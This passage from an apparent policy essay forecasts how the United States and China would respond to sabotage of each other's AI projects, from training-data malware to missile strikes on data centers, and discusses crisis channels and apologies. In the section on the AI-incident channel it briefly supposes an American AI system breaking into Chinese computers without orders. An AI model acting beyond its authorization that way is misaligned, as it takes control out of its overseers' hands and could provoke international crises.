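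International law would also give both governments an excuse for restraint. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* argues that corrupting the data used to train an AI system is unlikely to count as a use of force. It adds that no state has called even Stuxnet a use of force, though many commentators think it was. A leader who accepted this reasoning would not have to call the malware an armed attack.

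MIRI's account of tabletop exercises offers a little support for this forecast. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the players had no real voters or generals to satisfy. A more destructive cyberattack could provoke a much harsher response. Wildeford and Delaney note that US nuclear policy in 2018 left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

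### A night strike with no deaths

Suppose American missiles destroy a remote Chinese data center at night and kill nobody. China could call it an electrical accident for a few hours, as Iran did at Natanz in April 2021. But the US government would probably admit the strike quickly, because it would have to explain to Congress and the public why it had attacked a nuclear power. China's leaders would then have to respond to a public challenge.

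Chinese commanders would have to explain why their air defenses had failed, and some might want to make up for the failure by destroying an American site. Xi has less to fear from rivals than Jiang Zemin did, but he also has better weapons and perhaps less candid advice. He would probably retaliate openly without trying to kill Americans, for example by launching a large cyberattack on American data centers and halting exports of critical minerals. He might also destroy an American military drone. He could then declare the matter settled and promise to rebuild the Chinese data center on a larger scale, much as Jiang told students in 1999 to make the country stronger.

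A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas would be impossible to hide, since residents would film the fire and the government would confirm the attack within hours. Congress would almost certainly condemn China and demand a military response. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and meet the first one with "decisive force". A president who had announced such a policy would also face an audience cost for failing to carry it out.

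Even without that promise, the president would probably use force. People who had voted against data centers would still expect the government to stop foreign missiles from landing in Texas. The safest way to save face would be to attack the ship or submarine that fired the missiles, or a similar Chinese data center, and then stop. This forecast is quite uncertain, because no American president has had to respond to a missile attack on the mainland by a nuclear power.

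Sabotage on the ground would be easier to contain. Delaney suggests that China might secretly hire American criminals to cut cables or blow up a data center. The authorities could treat that as a crime for months while the president decided how publicly to accuse China.

### A strike that kills dozens of engineers

Xi's government hid its losses for eight months after the 2020 border clash with India, but those soldiers died in remote mountains. The deaths of dozens of engineers in a city would be much harder to hide, because their relatives and colleagues would know at once. The government would probably announce the deaths within a day or two and honor the victims as martyrs, as China did with the pilot Wang Wei. It would also try to control any gatherings. Protests would most likely start at universities, where many of the dead would have classmates and former teachers.

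Few Chinese officials would dare to argue publicly for a mild response. Deaths in the strike could change Xi's decision under the earlier condition (V + D > C). For illustration, suppose a missile attack on an American base has a deterrent value of V = 3 and the expected harm from the American response is C = 9. If the strike burns an empty data center and D is 4, V + D is 7 and Xi holds back. If it kills dozens of engineers and D rises to 7, V + D is 10, which exceeds C, and he fires.

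China's leader would be more likely to attack a base in the western Pacific than the US mainland, because American commanders could mistake missiles heading for the mainland for the start of a nuclear attack. To stop after that, China could follow the example of Iran's 2020 attack on al-Asad by giving some notice, firing at a base and announcing that its response was complete. But if the missiles killed many Americans, the US president would face the same pressure to retaliate.

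Governments have sometimes not openly used force in response to the killing of important scientists. In November 2020 attackers near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in Iran's nuclear weapons research, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring more uranium enrichment, but Iran did not openly attack Israel. But Iran was weaker than its enemies, and the attack killed one scientist rather than dozens.

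The United States would probably respond to a Chinese strike on an AI project with military force within days. Congress authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with only one vote against. A strike on an AI project would kill far fewer people, which might leave a little more room for debate, and the risk of nuclear war would frighten many members. A president could still try to limit the response to the Chinese units that carried out the attack, then accept a ceasefire that both governments could present as a success.

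Many AI researchers in American laboratories were born in China, so a Chinese strike on one of these laboratories might kill Chinese citizens. That would make the strike harder for China's government to defend at home. In the United States, angry people might also suspect the victims' Chinese-born colleagues.

The following observations would prove the main forecasts wrong:

| Attack | Forecast for China fails if | Forecast for the United States fails if |
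|---|---|---|
| Malware, found months later | China openly uses military force in response | The president openly uses military force in response |
| Night strike, no deaths | China only protests for a month, or attacks US territory with missiles | The president uses no military force within a month |
| Dozens of engineers killed | China conceals the deaths for over a week, or uses no military force within a month | The president uses no military force within a month |

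### Are data centers safer targets?

Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM could build data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to cause escalation. Trump's reluctance to kill Iranians over an unmanned drone in 2019 supports this idea, and so do wargames in which planners called for military strikes only after losing a crewed aircraft. Few people work inside a finished data center at night, so a careful attacker might destroy one without killing anyone.

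The comparison with drones is weaker in other respects. Iran shot down the American drone near its own coast, whereas a strike on an AI project would probably hit the target country's own territory, where people would wonder what might be hit next. In the survey by Shandler and colleagues, deaths raised support for retaliation only slightly, and the Chinese balloon of 2023 angered Congress even though it harmed no one.

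A data center under construction may have thousands of workers on site, and a cloud data center may run systems for banks or hospitals. In March 2026 a missile hit a data center in Tehran that belonged to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. If a data center also served the military, the attacked country's generals might take its destruction for the start of a war.

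A single strike would also be unlikely to stop a major AI project. MIRI argues that sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers can restart their work and spread it across sites. An attacker that wanted a long delay would have to hit many sites or attack repeatedly, and each attack would raise the chance of killing someone. It might also decide that researchers are harder to replace than buildings. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes the frequent assassination of leading AI researchers.

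Remote data centers would probably make restraint easier after one limited strike. They would do much less to keep the peace during a long campaign of sabotage, and a government that believed it could attack them safely might be more willing to begin such a campaign.

### Could the AI-incident channel carry an apology?

CNAS recounts that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Tsinghua CISS, a university research center in Beijing, had argued for talks on AI safety on the grounds that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations in one country can quickly spread to others.

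The channel would be most useful after a real accident. If an American AI system or volunteer hackers broke into Chinese computers without orders, US officials could explain what had happened, send technical evidence and apologize before the story spread. China might not believe them, but it would have an explanation that allowed it to hold back.

A crisis communication channel between governments works only if officials respond when the other side calls. Senior Chinese officials kept the American ambassador waiting after the EP-3 collision, and China's defense minister refused a call after the balloon shootdown. Officials may need time to agree on a position, or may worry that talking to the attacker will make them look weak.

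Before a deliberate strike, the attacker could use the channel to warn the other side to evacuate the site. A data center can't be moved in an hour, so the warning could save lives without saving many of the machines. But it would alert air defenses, and the target's leaders might treat it as an ultimatum.

Apologizing afterward would be much harder. Clinton could call the 1999 embassy bombing a mistake and still defend the air war, and the United States could express sorrow in the 2001 letter without accepting blame. A president who had ordered the destruction of a Chinese AI project could not call it a mistake. The president would probably have told Americans that the strike was necessary for their survival, and an apology would contradict that claim.

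An apology would also undermine MAIM, which depends on each state believing that its rivals would attack again if necessary. The United States would give up its threat if it apologized and promised not to repeat the strike, but China would have little reason to take an apology seriously if the threat remained. A deliberate strike thus gives the target a stronger military reason to retaliate (a higher V) than an accident does, because the attacker may well come back when the project recovers.

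Governments sometimes apologize for part of a deliberate act. In June 2016, seven months after Turkey shot down a Russian jet, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wrote to Putin expressing regret and sympathy to the dead pilot's family. The Kremlin called this an apology, while Turkish officials described it in softer terms. By then Russia had restricted Turkish food imports and package holidays to Turkey, so Erdoğan had a strong economic reason to settle.

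After an AI strike, officials could use the channel to negotiate a similar letter that expresses regret for the deaths and offers compensation to the families without admitting that the strike was wrong. The attacker could also offer to limit its own AI development. This offer would give the target's leaders a concession to show their public, but the attacker's leaders would have to defend it at home.
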